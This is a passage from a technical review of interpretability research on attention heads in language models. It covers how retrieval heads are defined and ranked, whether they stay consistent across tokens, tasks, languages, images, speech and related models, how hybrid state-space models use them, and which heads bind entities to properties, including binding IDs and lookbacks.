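Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in two models. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's output from the intact run, and measured how much the correct answer recovered. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

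One possible explanation is that some heads add to the answer's logit directly, but later layers cancel the effect. This might apply to several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B, which score highly on logit contribution but not on patching. Another possible explanation is that several heads supply the same information, so restoring any one of them has little effect. Gema and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They conclude that the heads form a "collectively causal retrieval circuit" and that individual heads on the list may not be essential.

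The evidence for a collective effect is good, because removing the heads together makes the model do badly. Calling them a circuit also suggests that they could do the retrieval on their own, which the experiments don't show.

A search can account for heads that duplicate each other by disabling the heads it has already selected before measuring the effect of each remaining one. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) includes a ranking made this way. In the invented model with two parallel gender heads, testing one head at a time would miss both, but this procedure would detect the second head once the first was disabled.

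Patching can still find useful heads. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compared patching with an attention-based score for finding heads that point to the evidence behind an answer in documents with text and images. The heads found by patching were consistently better.

### Heads for context and heads for memory

A model can answer a question from the text it is given or from what it learned in training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialise in one or the other. They used questions with passages edited to support a false answer. For example, a passage might say that the boxer Mike Tyson was a firefighter. If the model answers "firefighter", it must have used the passage.

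To measure how much each head contributed, they used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method with which Voita and colleagues ranked translation heads. A head's score is its average relevance $R_h$ to the false answer when the passage is present, minus its average relevance to the true answer when there is no passage:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

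The "in-context" heads are the 100 with the highest scores, and the "parametric" heads are the 100 with the lowest. A head that matters equally in both settings scores zero and belongs to neither group, however important it is.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 heads of the kind relevant to the test, in-context or parametric, lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 copy-based heads. In-context and parametric heads are not fully separate, because removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory. Removing parametric heads had little effect when a passage was present.

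Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that this is because some in-context heads process the question. They distinguished "task" heads, for which the question's tokens are most relevant, from "retrieval" heads, for which the answer's tokens in the passage are most relevant. Task heads were most active in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones, which again suggests that retrieval happens in stages.

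They then tried to switch these functions on. They hid the title of a poem in a short biography and forced 40 retrieval heads to attend to the title. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced it with 93% recall, compared with 16% for random heads. For the task heads, they recorded outputs on a question such as "In which place was he born?" and inserted them while the model read a different biography with no question. The model gave the matching fact with 95% recall, compared with 18% for random heads. The poem test shows that the retrieval heads can copy what they attend to, but not that they would have found the title themselves, because the experimenters chose where the heads attended.

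### Heads that need the whole context

Another definition comes from work on reducing the memory that models need for long texts. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache takes at least 137 GB for a million tokens in Llama-3-8B. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) wanted to shrink it by letting most heads keep only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They define a retrieval head as one that changes the model's output substantially when its attention is restricted in this way.

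To find these heads, they blend each head's normal attention with the restricted version, using a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{restricted attention}$$

Training adjusts only the gates, using long texts that contain ten random 32-word passkeys which the model has to repeat. It minimises the squared difference between the gated model's final hidden states and the original model's on the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. A head with a closed gate still works on nearby text, whereas causal head gating removes the head.

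A Llama-2-7B model that kept the full cache in 25% of its heads performed comparably to the full model on the needle test, as did a Llama-3-8B model that kept it in 50%. Xiao and colleagues choose these percentages and then set the threshold for $\alpha$ to match, so the percentages don't measure how many retrieval heads exist. The best choice of heads may also depend on the task, which is why *PeekKV* (2026) argues against a fixed ranking.

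### How rare are retrieval heads?

The share of heads that count as retrieval heads ranges from less than 1% to half, depending on the definition.

| Definition | Model | Share selected | What determines the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-based, score above 0.5 | Several, up to 34B | 0.1–0.8% | Threshold |
| Copy-based, score above 0.1 | Several, up to 34B | 3–6% | Threshold |
| Contrastive | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% (8 heads) | Number chosen in advance |
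| Query-focused | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% (16 heads) | Number chosen in advance |
| Logit contribution | Qwen3-8B | about 4% (50 heads) | Largest number removed |
| In-context | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% (100 heads) | Number chosen in advance |
| Needs full cache | Llama-2-7B | 25% | Memory budget |
| Needs full cache | Llama-3-8B | 50% of key-value heads | Memory budget |

In most of these studies, the researchers chose how many heads to select, so the small number selected isn't evidence that retrieval heads are rare. Judging by the distribution of scores, though, literal copying and direct contributions to the answer do seem to be concentrated in a small share of heads. In the original tests, between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token. In all six models that Gema and colleagues studied, a few heads had large logit-contribution scores, while most had scores near zero.

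The cache results suggest that many more heads make some use of distant text. Grouped-query attention explains part of the 50% figure for Llama-3-8B, because four query heads share each set of keys and values, and all four keep the full cache if one of them needs it. But if only 5% of the model's 1,024 query heads needed the full cache, they would occupy at most 51 of its 256 key-value heads, or 20%. The rest of the gap could mean that additional heads are useful over long distances, or that Xiao and colleagues kept the full cache for more heads than necessary.

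## Are retrieval heads the same across tokens, tasks and models?

Within one model, retrieval heads are mostly the same across tokens and tasks. Which heads do the copying varies from token to token, but nearly all of them come from a fixed pool of roughly a tenth of the model's heads, and heads found on one task usually matter for similar tasks. Models that start from the same base model also share retrieval heads. Separately trained models are harder to compare, because head 24 in one model doesn't correspond to head 24 in another.

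### From one token to the next

Most retrieval scores are averages over many tests, so they can't show whether the same heads copy at every token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues recorded which heads were active at each step while five models repeated a random string (the needle) hidden in a long text. They counted a head as active if it copied the current token from the needle, the same rule used in the copy-based score. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once, but only about 13 at a time.

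The active heads overlapped only partly with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most on average. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.35. The active set also changes quickly. Its similarity from one token to the next was only 0.28, which means that two sets of 13 heads would share five or six.

The all-or-nothing rule may exaggerate this, because a slight shift in attention can make a head count as inactive even though its output barely changes.

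Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed pool. As evidence, they point out that the similarity falls when they lengthen the fixed list, from 0.35 with 20 heads to 0.21 with 50 and 0.12 with 100. But it would fall even if every active head were on the longer list. With $n$ active heads, a list of $k$ heads and $x$ heads in both, the similarity is

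$$J = \frac{x}{n + k - x}$$

If all 13 active heads are on a list of 100, the value is 13/100 = 0.13, the highest possible. The reported value is 0.1236.

The same formula gives a minimum overlap of $kJ$, because $x$ can't exceed $n$ and the denominator is therefore at least $k$. For a list of 100, the minimum is 12.36 heads out of an average of 12.97 active heads, or 95%. This minimum holds even though the number of active heads varies from step to step, as long as both averages cover the same steps. The table gives the results for all five models.

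| Model | Active heads per step | Highest possible similarity to top 100 | Reported similarity | Active heads in top 50 (at least) | Active heads in top 100 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.97 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 81% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.69 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.202 | 0.180 | 74% | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.20 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 90% | 98% |
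| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 88% | 98% |

One hundred heads are between 6% and 15% of the heads in these models, so the figures support the view that Lin and colleagues reject, at least for this task. Lin and colleagues are right that there is a long tail. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least 138 of the 238 heads that were ever active are outside the top 100, but together they account for less than 5% of the activity.

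### Masking the active heads

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step twice. The first run showed which heads were copying, and the second generated the token with those heads masked. Llama 3.1 8B then failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list reduced accuracy much less. In texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% as the number of masked active heads rose to 20 per step. Some previously inactive heads from the fixed top 20 started copying, but not enough to recover the correct answer.

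Lin and colleagues call the active heads irreplaceable. The result is good evidence that the model depends on them, but the comparison with the fixed list is uneven. The first run identifies exactly the heads that are attending to the right token, and the second removes them. Removing a fixed list of about 13 heads will always leave some of those heads in place, so the comparison doesn't show that the fixed list contains the wrong heads.

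They also found that the model's final hidden state predicts which heads are active, both at the current token and a few tokens ahead, and they interpret this as a planning mechanism. There are simpler explanations. The hidden state at the current token already includes those heads' outputs. And because the format is always the same, the model's position in the answer could predict both the hidden state and the active heads.

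In practice, tracking the active heads helps only a little. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a set of documents a model could see while it answered questions. Predicting the best five heads at each step gave Llama 3.1 8B an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for five fixed heads. In three other models the gain was below 0.02, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads scored higher, at 0.54 against 0.50.

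### From one task to another

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared eight tasks that ask for facts from the annual reports US companies file with regulators. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked heads by the query-focused score for every task. They removed one task's top heads and measured accuracy on all eight. This generally lowered accuracy on the other tasks too, so the tasks seem to draw on a shared pool of heads. Patching the removed heads' normal outputs back in restored much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while patching in control heads did not.

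The three models agreed little on which task's heads do the most harm when removed. For any two models, one model's results explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in the other's ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15). The models agreed more on which tasks are harmed most, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59.

Anand and colleagues conclude that models use different populations of heads but are vulnerable on the same tasks. The low correlation is weak evidence that the populations differ. If a model's eight lists of heads come mostly from one pool, removing the heads on any list should do similar damage. The remaining differences would be largely noise, which would not correlate between models even if their retrieval worked in the same way. The agreement on vulnerable tasks may reflect the tasks themselves, for example because some answers are longer or harder to find.

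All eight tasks extract facts from one kind of document, and tasks that differ more seem to share fewer heads. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that retrieval scores for question answering had much less in common with scores for a task that asks for document numbers as citations. The paper suggests that there are task-specific subsets of retrieval heads. Text length seems to matter less, since Zhang and colleagues found that query-focused heads selected on 32,000-token texts also worked well on 128,000-token texts.

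### From one language to another

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, ran the needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans, translating the same three needles into each language. Between 41% and 58% of the retrieval heads they found were common to all five languages.

| Model | Retrieval heads | In all five languages | In only one language |
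|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 of 784 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 of 1,024 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 212 of 1,024 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

These lists are much longer than usual. Patel and colleagues say they use the original definition of a retrieval head, but they give the threshold as 0.01, not 0.1. That would explain why 18% to 26% of heads qualify, compared with 3% to 6% in the original study. With a threshold this low, a head that scores 0.011 in German and 0.009 in the other languages counts as specific to German, so the last column may include a lot of noise.

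Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that connect two languages. In this version of the test, the text and needle are in English and the model has to answer in another language. (For answers in English, the text is in Chinese.) A separate language model matches each word of the answer with its source in the needle. A head scores if its largest attention weight falls on the matching source word. They call the heads that pass "retrieval-transition heads".

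In Qwen2.5-7B, the 15 strongest transition heads and the 15 strongest ordinary retrieval heads had two heads in common for English, German and Swahili each, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The top 100 of each kind had 57 to 71 in common, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The two tests therefore find much the same group of heads but rank them differently. The strongest transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads are in the last three.

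Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind while the models solved school mathematics problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and language | Intact | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 73.2 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
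| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 33.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

These results show that the transition heads matter, but not that their role is to move information between languages, because the question and the answer were in the same language in every masking test. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models reason in an internal form that is not tied to the output language, and that transition heads help turn it into words.

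Masking transition heads may also do broader damage. Patel and colleagues looked at the German questions from a multilingual exam test that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both kinds of masking. Incoherent text made up 64% of the failures with transition heads masked, compared with 13% with retrieval heads masked. A more direct test would mask the heads while the model reads in one language and answers in another.

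### Images and speech

Many models that accept images or sound start from an existing language model, whose attention heads process image or audio tokens alongside text. The language model's retrieval heads might therefore also handle the new inputs.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the heads that read text in images are also retrieval heads. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025), Baek, Chang and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are "clearly distinct", with a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 in InternVL-8B. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that between 74% and 85% of the reading heads in Qwen3-VL were also retrieval heads.

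The measurements differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Two sets of equal size share about half of their heads at a Jaccard similarity of 0.35, and about a quarter at 0.13. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's heads would have a similarity of about 0.03. The 2025 results therefore also show substantial overlap, particularly in Qwen2-VL.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, made a cleaner comparison between sound and images. They inserted a six-digit number into a long video, either as speech or in an on-screen banner shown for one second, and kept everything else the same. The question was always "What is the secret number?". They scored each head by its attention from the question to the number, minus its attention to the same place when the question was uninformative.

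In eight models that accept both sound and video, between 69% and 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for spoken and displayed numbers. The overlap was lower between spoken digits and objects in natural images. Which heads are involved therefore seems to depend more on what is being retrieved than on whether it is audio or visual.

Removing the top 5% of heads cut Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0%, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%. A much smaller group of 14 heads ranked in the top 20 for both speech and display. Removing these heads lowered accuracy on visual mathematics problems by 22 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For 14 heads chosen for finding natural images, the difference was only 2.5 points.

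In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models ordinary pictures, described a person or object to find, and asked for the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by how much it attended to the right region while the model wrote the coordinates. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place.

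These heads differ at least partly from the ones that retrieve text, because masking text retrieval heads did much less harm on this task. Besides drawing boxes, they also help answer questions about spatial relations. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them cut accuracy on such questions from 78.2% to 36.9%, while masking random heads changed it by less than two points.

### Do separate models share heads?

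Park and colleagues also provide the best evidence that related models use the same heads. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both use a Llama 3 language model but have different image encoders and different training. Park and colleagues found the top 20 heads in each model and masked the same-numbered heads in the other. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. The heads evidently belong to the shared language model and keep their role through quite different later training.

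Wang, Li and colleagues found the same kind of inheritance in text-retrieval scores. The scores of the SALMONN models, which accept sound, had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with those of the vision-language models they came from.

Models that look independent may share components, so similarities between them need careful interpretation. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that image retrieval heads occupy the same middle layers in four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models. The paper suggests that this reflects the architecture and training on several images, because different organisations trained the two families on different data. But according to Park and colleagues, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both use Qwen3-8B as their language model, which could explain the common position.

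### When the documents change places

A head might look like a retrieval head only because the relevant text happens to be where it usually attends. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, controlled for this with 5,000 questions that each came with two relevant documents and eight distractors. They moved the relevant pair through all nine positions among the distractors. A head counted as an "expert head" only if, at every position of the pair, it gave both relevant documents more attention than any distractor in over 60% of cases and was in the top 10% for average attention to them.

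Eighteen heads passed in Llama-3-8B, 12 in Mistral-7B and 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, less than 2% of the heads in each model. The heads were mostly in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and somewhat deeper in Qwen. They attended to the right documents more often when the model's answer was correct.

On HotpotQA, the dataset that supplied the 5,000 questions, five of these heads in Llama voted on which documents were relevant and put the right ones in the top two places 90.7% of the time. The best separate search model scored 75.2%. Wu, Qu and colleagues say that expert heads beat the search models on all three of their datasets, but on one of the other two the best Llama result was 77.3% against 77.1%, and Mistral's heads did worse than the search model. Their results show that a few heads attend to relevant text wherever it is, but they did not test whether the models need those heads to answer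 by removing them.

### Models with little or no attention

State-space models such as Mamba compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a growing key-value cache, and they are often weaker at retrieving exact details. Hybrid models combine this design with attention, so researchers can study what the remaining attention heads do.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) divides retrieval into two steps. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head first collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. At the word "Answer:", an "aggregate" head in a later layer then attends to the line break of the right option and copies its letter. Bick and colleagues found that the same heads also help to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. Lieberum and colleagues saw the second step in Chinchilla's "correct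 letter" heads.

A version of Llama 3.1 8B cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one head kept in each of the last two of those layers, scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. The full model depends much less on these two heads. When it had to look up one of 20 keys, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads must do some of the same work.

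The aggregate head is head 24 in layer 17. The head in the same position in the earlier Llama-3-8B is one of that model's 18 expert heads. Eighteen heads chosen at random would include any particular head less than 2% of the time, so two quite different methods have probably found the same head.

State-space models have components that perform both steps, but they need more of them, and their equivalent of an attention pattern is blurred. In hybrid models, attention heads do much of the second step. One hybrid, Zamba2-7B, has about six state-space layers for each attention layer. When Bick and colleagues prevented nine of its attention heads from reading earlier text at the final token, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

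Those nine heads were chosen for their importance to MMLU. When Bick and colleagues instead removed the ten heads most important for looking up keys, the MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 63.0%. The two experiments disabled heads in slightly different ways, but the gap between their results suggests that the most important heads vary by task, even in a model with few attention heads.

They also trained each layer of a state-space model to imitate the matching layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing one state-space layer at a time with Llama's original attention layer barely changed the score or lowered it, except at layer 17, where it raised the score to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer raised the score from 33% to 44%.

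In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this finding to design hybrids. They ranked the heads of Llama 3.2 1B by how much removing each one harmed key lookup, kept the top few and replaced the rest with state-space components. They then trained the whole hybrid to imitate the original model. The table gives the hybrid's results on tests that rely heavily on the context, including MMLU and GSM8K.

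| Attention heads kept (of 512) | Average score, as % of original model's | Key lookup accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 95.8 | 99.3 |

A hybrid of Qwen2.5-1.5B with ten attention heads reached 96.4%. Xiao and colleagues gave a full key-value cache to far more heads, 25% to 50% of them, likely in part because they left the model's weights unchanged, whereas the hybrids could learn to work without the missing heads. Ten heads are enough for a small model trained to work without the rest, but the original model may use many more.

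## Which heads link an entity to its properties?

For a head to copy the right word from a text that lists seven objects in seven boxes, the model has to represent which object goes with which box. Researchers call this binding. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads that do this in Llama-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads.

The prompts begin like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", continue through seven boxes, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The object comes before its box so that an induction head can't find the answer by matching the repeated words and copying what followed, as it could if the text had said "Box F contains the apple". Only a comma follows the first "F", so the model has to work out what the box holds.

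### Four groups of heads

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with path patching and found four groups of heads. In the order in which the model runs them, they are:

1. Five "structure readers" (layers 8 to 12) work at the first "F", in "The apple is in Box F". They attend mostly to tokens in the same clause.
2. Twenty "position detectors" (layers 1 to 13) work at the second "F", in the question. They attend to the first "F" and copy information that the structure readers left there.
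3. Seven "position transmitters" (layers 11 to 19) work at the last token, "the". They attend to the second "F" and bring its information to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty "value fetchers" (layers 14 to 29) also work at the last token. The transmitted information enters their queries, so it affects where they attend. They attend to "apple" and copy it.

The value fetchers therefore copy "apple" straight from its own token to the end of the prompt, and the first three groups only direct them to that token. The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla work similarly.

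Prakash and colleagues supported this route with a separate test, in which they blocked the last token from attending to one earlier token at a time. The model needed this attention to the second "F" in its early layers and to "apple" in its later ones. Blocking attention to a random token did no harm.

The first three groups overlap. Head 23 of layer 11 belongs to all of them, so its label depends on the token where it is working. A head's weights are the same at every token, so the three labels may describe a single operation at three different tokens. Because of overlaps like this, the circuit's total of 72 heads includes only 67 different heads.

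### What the heads pass to each other

The first groups of heads could be passing on the object ("apple"), the label ("F") or the position of the answer (first in the list). To find out which, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt and patched the heads' outputs from that run into the original one. They designed three kinds of second prompt so that each kind of information would produce a different answer.

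This example follows their design, with three boxes for brevity. In the original prompt, the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and the document is in Box X, and the question is about Box F. In the second prompt, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the key is in Box C.

| Information tested | Box in the second prompt's question | Answer if the patched heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
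| Object | B | "cup", the second prompt's own answer |
| Label | Q | "computer", which is in Box Q in the original |
| Position | C | "document", third in the original list, as Box C is in the second |

The last row gives the most distinctive result. "Document" isn't the right answer to either prompt, and the second prompt doesn't contain the word. If patching produces it, the heads must have carried something like the position "third".

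To catch heads that work only as a group, Prakash and colleagues used a method called desiderata-based component masking, which searches for a whole set at once. Each head $h$ gets a number $W_h$, where 1 keeps its original output and 0 replaces it with the output from the second prompt. Training minimises

$$-\text{logit}(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_h (1 - W_h)$$

The first term favours the answer that the test predicts, such as "document". The second, with $\lambda = 0.01$, favours replacing few heads.

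All 40 value fetchers carried the object. In the two middle groups, 14 of the 20 position detectors (70%) and 5 of the 7 position transmitters (71%) mainly carried position. The structure readers responded to none of the three tests. They are named only for their attention patterns, and Prakash and colleagues call their function a mystery.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model numbers the object-box pairs from the beginning, so "position" here doesn't seem to mean a count of tokens. They changed the second prompt and checked how often the patched position transmitters still moved the answer to the expected place. This happened 35% of the time with irrelevant text at the start and 38% with extra words between an object and its box. The rate fell to 25% when they added another object and box at the start and expected the model to ignore that pair. The wording also matters, since the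 rate was only 18% when they changed "is in" to "is not in" for the queried box.

Even the highest of these rates is well below half, though choosing randomly among seven objects would give only 14%. The position transmitters influence the answer, but other information must matter too.

### How much of the task the circuit explains

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cut-off. Prakash and colleagues kept the top 90, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. To test the circuit, they mean-ablated all the heads outside it and kept all the MLPs. They also tested the same heads in three versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned for conversation or arithmetic.

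| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so accuracy depends heavily on which heads are chosen. The circuit and the full model are equally accurate, but they may not succeed on the same prompts. Each is wrong 34% of the time, so in principle only one of them could be right on as many as 68% of prompts.

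Removing one group at a time shows that the circuit is incomplete.

| Group removed | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Position detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Position transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Value fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The full model does better than the circuit in every row, either because the circuit omits some useful heads or because backup heads take over. The position detectors look hardest to replace. The structure readers, whose function is the least certain, matter least of all the groups and much less than the position detectors.

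Prakash and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch and found one with 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in the Llama-7B circuit. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the mechanism. But part of the difference in size comes from their procedure, which started from 200 heads in Goat-7B and only 90 in Llama-7B. When they kept only the 175 Goat-7B heads in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Many of the heads they describe as added were therefore probably useful before fine-tuning.

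Researchers looked for where the fine-tuned models improve by copying head outputs from one model into another on the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This shows that the models represent the answer in compatible ways, but it doesn't locate the improvement in the value fetchers. These heads come last in the chain, so better information from any earlier step would also improve their output. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped, which suggests that some of the improvement comes earlier.

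All of this evidence comes from one model and three models derived from it. The prompts have seven boxes and single-token objects, and nothing is put into a box, removed or moved. Llama-7B also gets a third of the questions wrong, so the circuit explains an unreliable ability.

### Do the value fetchers deserve their name?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, re-tested all 40 value fetchers on 500 prompts. The researchers had built a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 designs experiments on the heads of published circuits and describes what each head does. Its descriptions of several value fetchers did not match the published label, so the researchers checked the heads themselves.

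They measured how often each head attends most to the right object. They then converted its output directly into vocabulary scores, a technique called the logit lens, to see how often a wrong object from the prompt came top. Finally, they patched in the head's output from another prompt and counted how often the right answer became at least 1% more likely, which would suggest that the head had been doing harm. These four heads show the range:

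| Layer and head | Attends most to right object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching helps the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18, 3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24, 5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14, 13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Haklay and colleagues set no passing threshold, so the number of labels that held depends on the threshold chosen. Twelve of the 40 heads attend most to the right object in more than half of the prompts. Five write a wrong object more strongly than any other word in more than half of the prompts. No head exceeded 18% on the third test, so few of them interfere often.

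The label fits the group better than it fits most of the individual heads. A head that attends to the right object 30% of the time still does so far more often than random choice among the prompt's tokens would. Forty such heads could together favour the right object even if each often attends to another. Some errors may also start earlier in the chain, because a head that copies from the position it receives will copy the wrong object when that position is wrong. This explanation is less convincing for the head in layer 24, which favours a wrong object two thirds of the time even though the model is right two thirds of the time.

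Haklay and colleagues also tested whether the four groups reflect real similarities between heads. They swapped the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published groups scored 0.17 and random ones −0.24, so the grouping captures a real but loose similarity.

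The problem also occurs outside the box task. The same study re-tested a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Binding IDs

If the heads are this uneven, the information they exchange might be easier to describe than the heads. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) took this approach in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studying the residual stream without identifying any heads. They propose that a model marks each pair with a shared tag, or binding ID. In the box task, "apple" and "F" would both get tag 0, "computer" and "Q" tag 1, and so on. To answer the question, the model would read the tag at "F" and look for an object with the same tag.

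Their main task used people and countries instead of boxes, such as Alice living in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. In Llama-30B, they tested two properties that such tags should have:

- *Factorizability* means that each token's activations hold both the word and its tag, and nothing else that matters for the answer. If the experimenter replaces the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text, Alice should now live in the capital of that country.
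- *Position independence* means that the model finds a match by its tag, wherever the token stands. The experimenter can change the position signal on two names' activations until the names have swapped places, and the answers should stay the same.

Both predictions held, apart from a slight general preference for countries in later positions. "Position independence" need not contradict the circuit in Llama-7B, because the two studies mean different things by position. Feng and Steinhardt moved tokens that already had tags, and those tags could still record the order in which the pairs first appeared. Prakash and colleagues think the position heads carry roughly this information.

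Feng and Steinhardt next asked whether the model simply adds the tag to the word. If $f_A(a)$ is the vector for attribute $a$ and $b_A(k)$ the vector for tag $k$, the activations at the attribute would be

$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

with a similar sum for entities. The word cancels out when one subtracts the representation of a word with tag 0 from that of the same word with tag 1. In practice, they averaged the difference between second and first attributes over 500 samples to get $\Delta = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding $\Delta$ to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second should then swap their tags.

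Swapping the tags changed which attribute the model linked to each person. Accuracy on the original pairs was at least 99% without any change. Swapping the attributes' tags reduced it to 0% for one person and 3% for the other, and swapping the entities' tags reduced it to 0% and 1%. Swapping both kinds, which should restore the original pairs, brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

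Binding ID vectors also work across tasks, though less accurately. With three people and three countries, vectors taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and those from a task with longer, biographical attributes gave 47%, against 33% for guessing. Mixtures of two vectors often worked too, but when two vectors were close together, the model confused the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and Llama model they tested, and the swaps became more effective with model size, but they also describe a question-answering task where models use a different mechanism.

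They speculate that some attention heads compare these tags, since an attention score measures how well two vectors match, but they did not look for such heads.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how the comparison could work. In what they call a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits beside content the model may need later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need that content. A QK circuit matches the pointer to the address, and an OV circuit brings the payload to the pointer's token.

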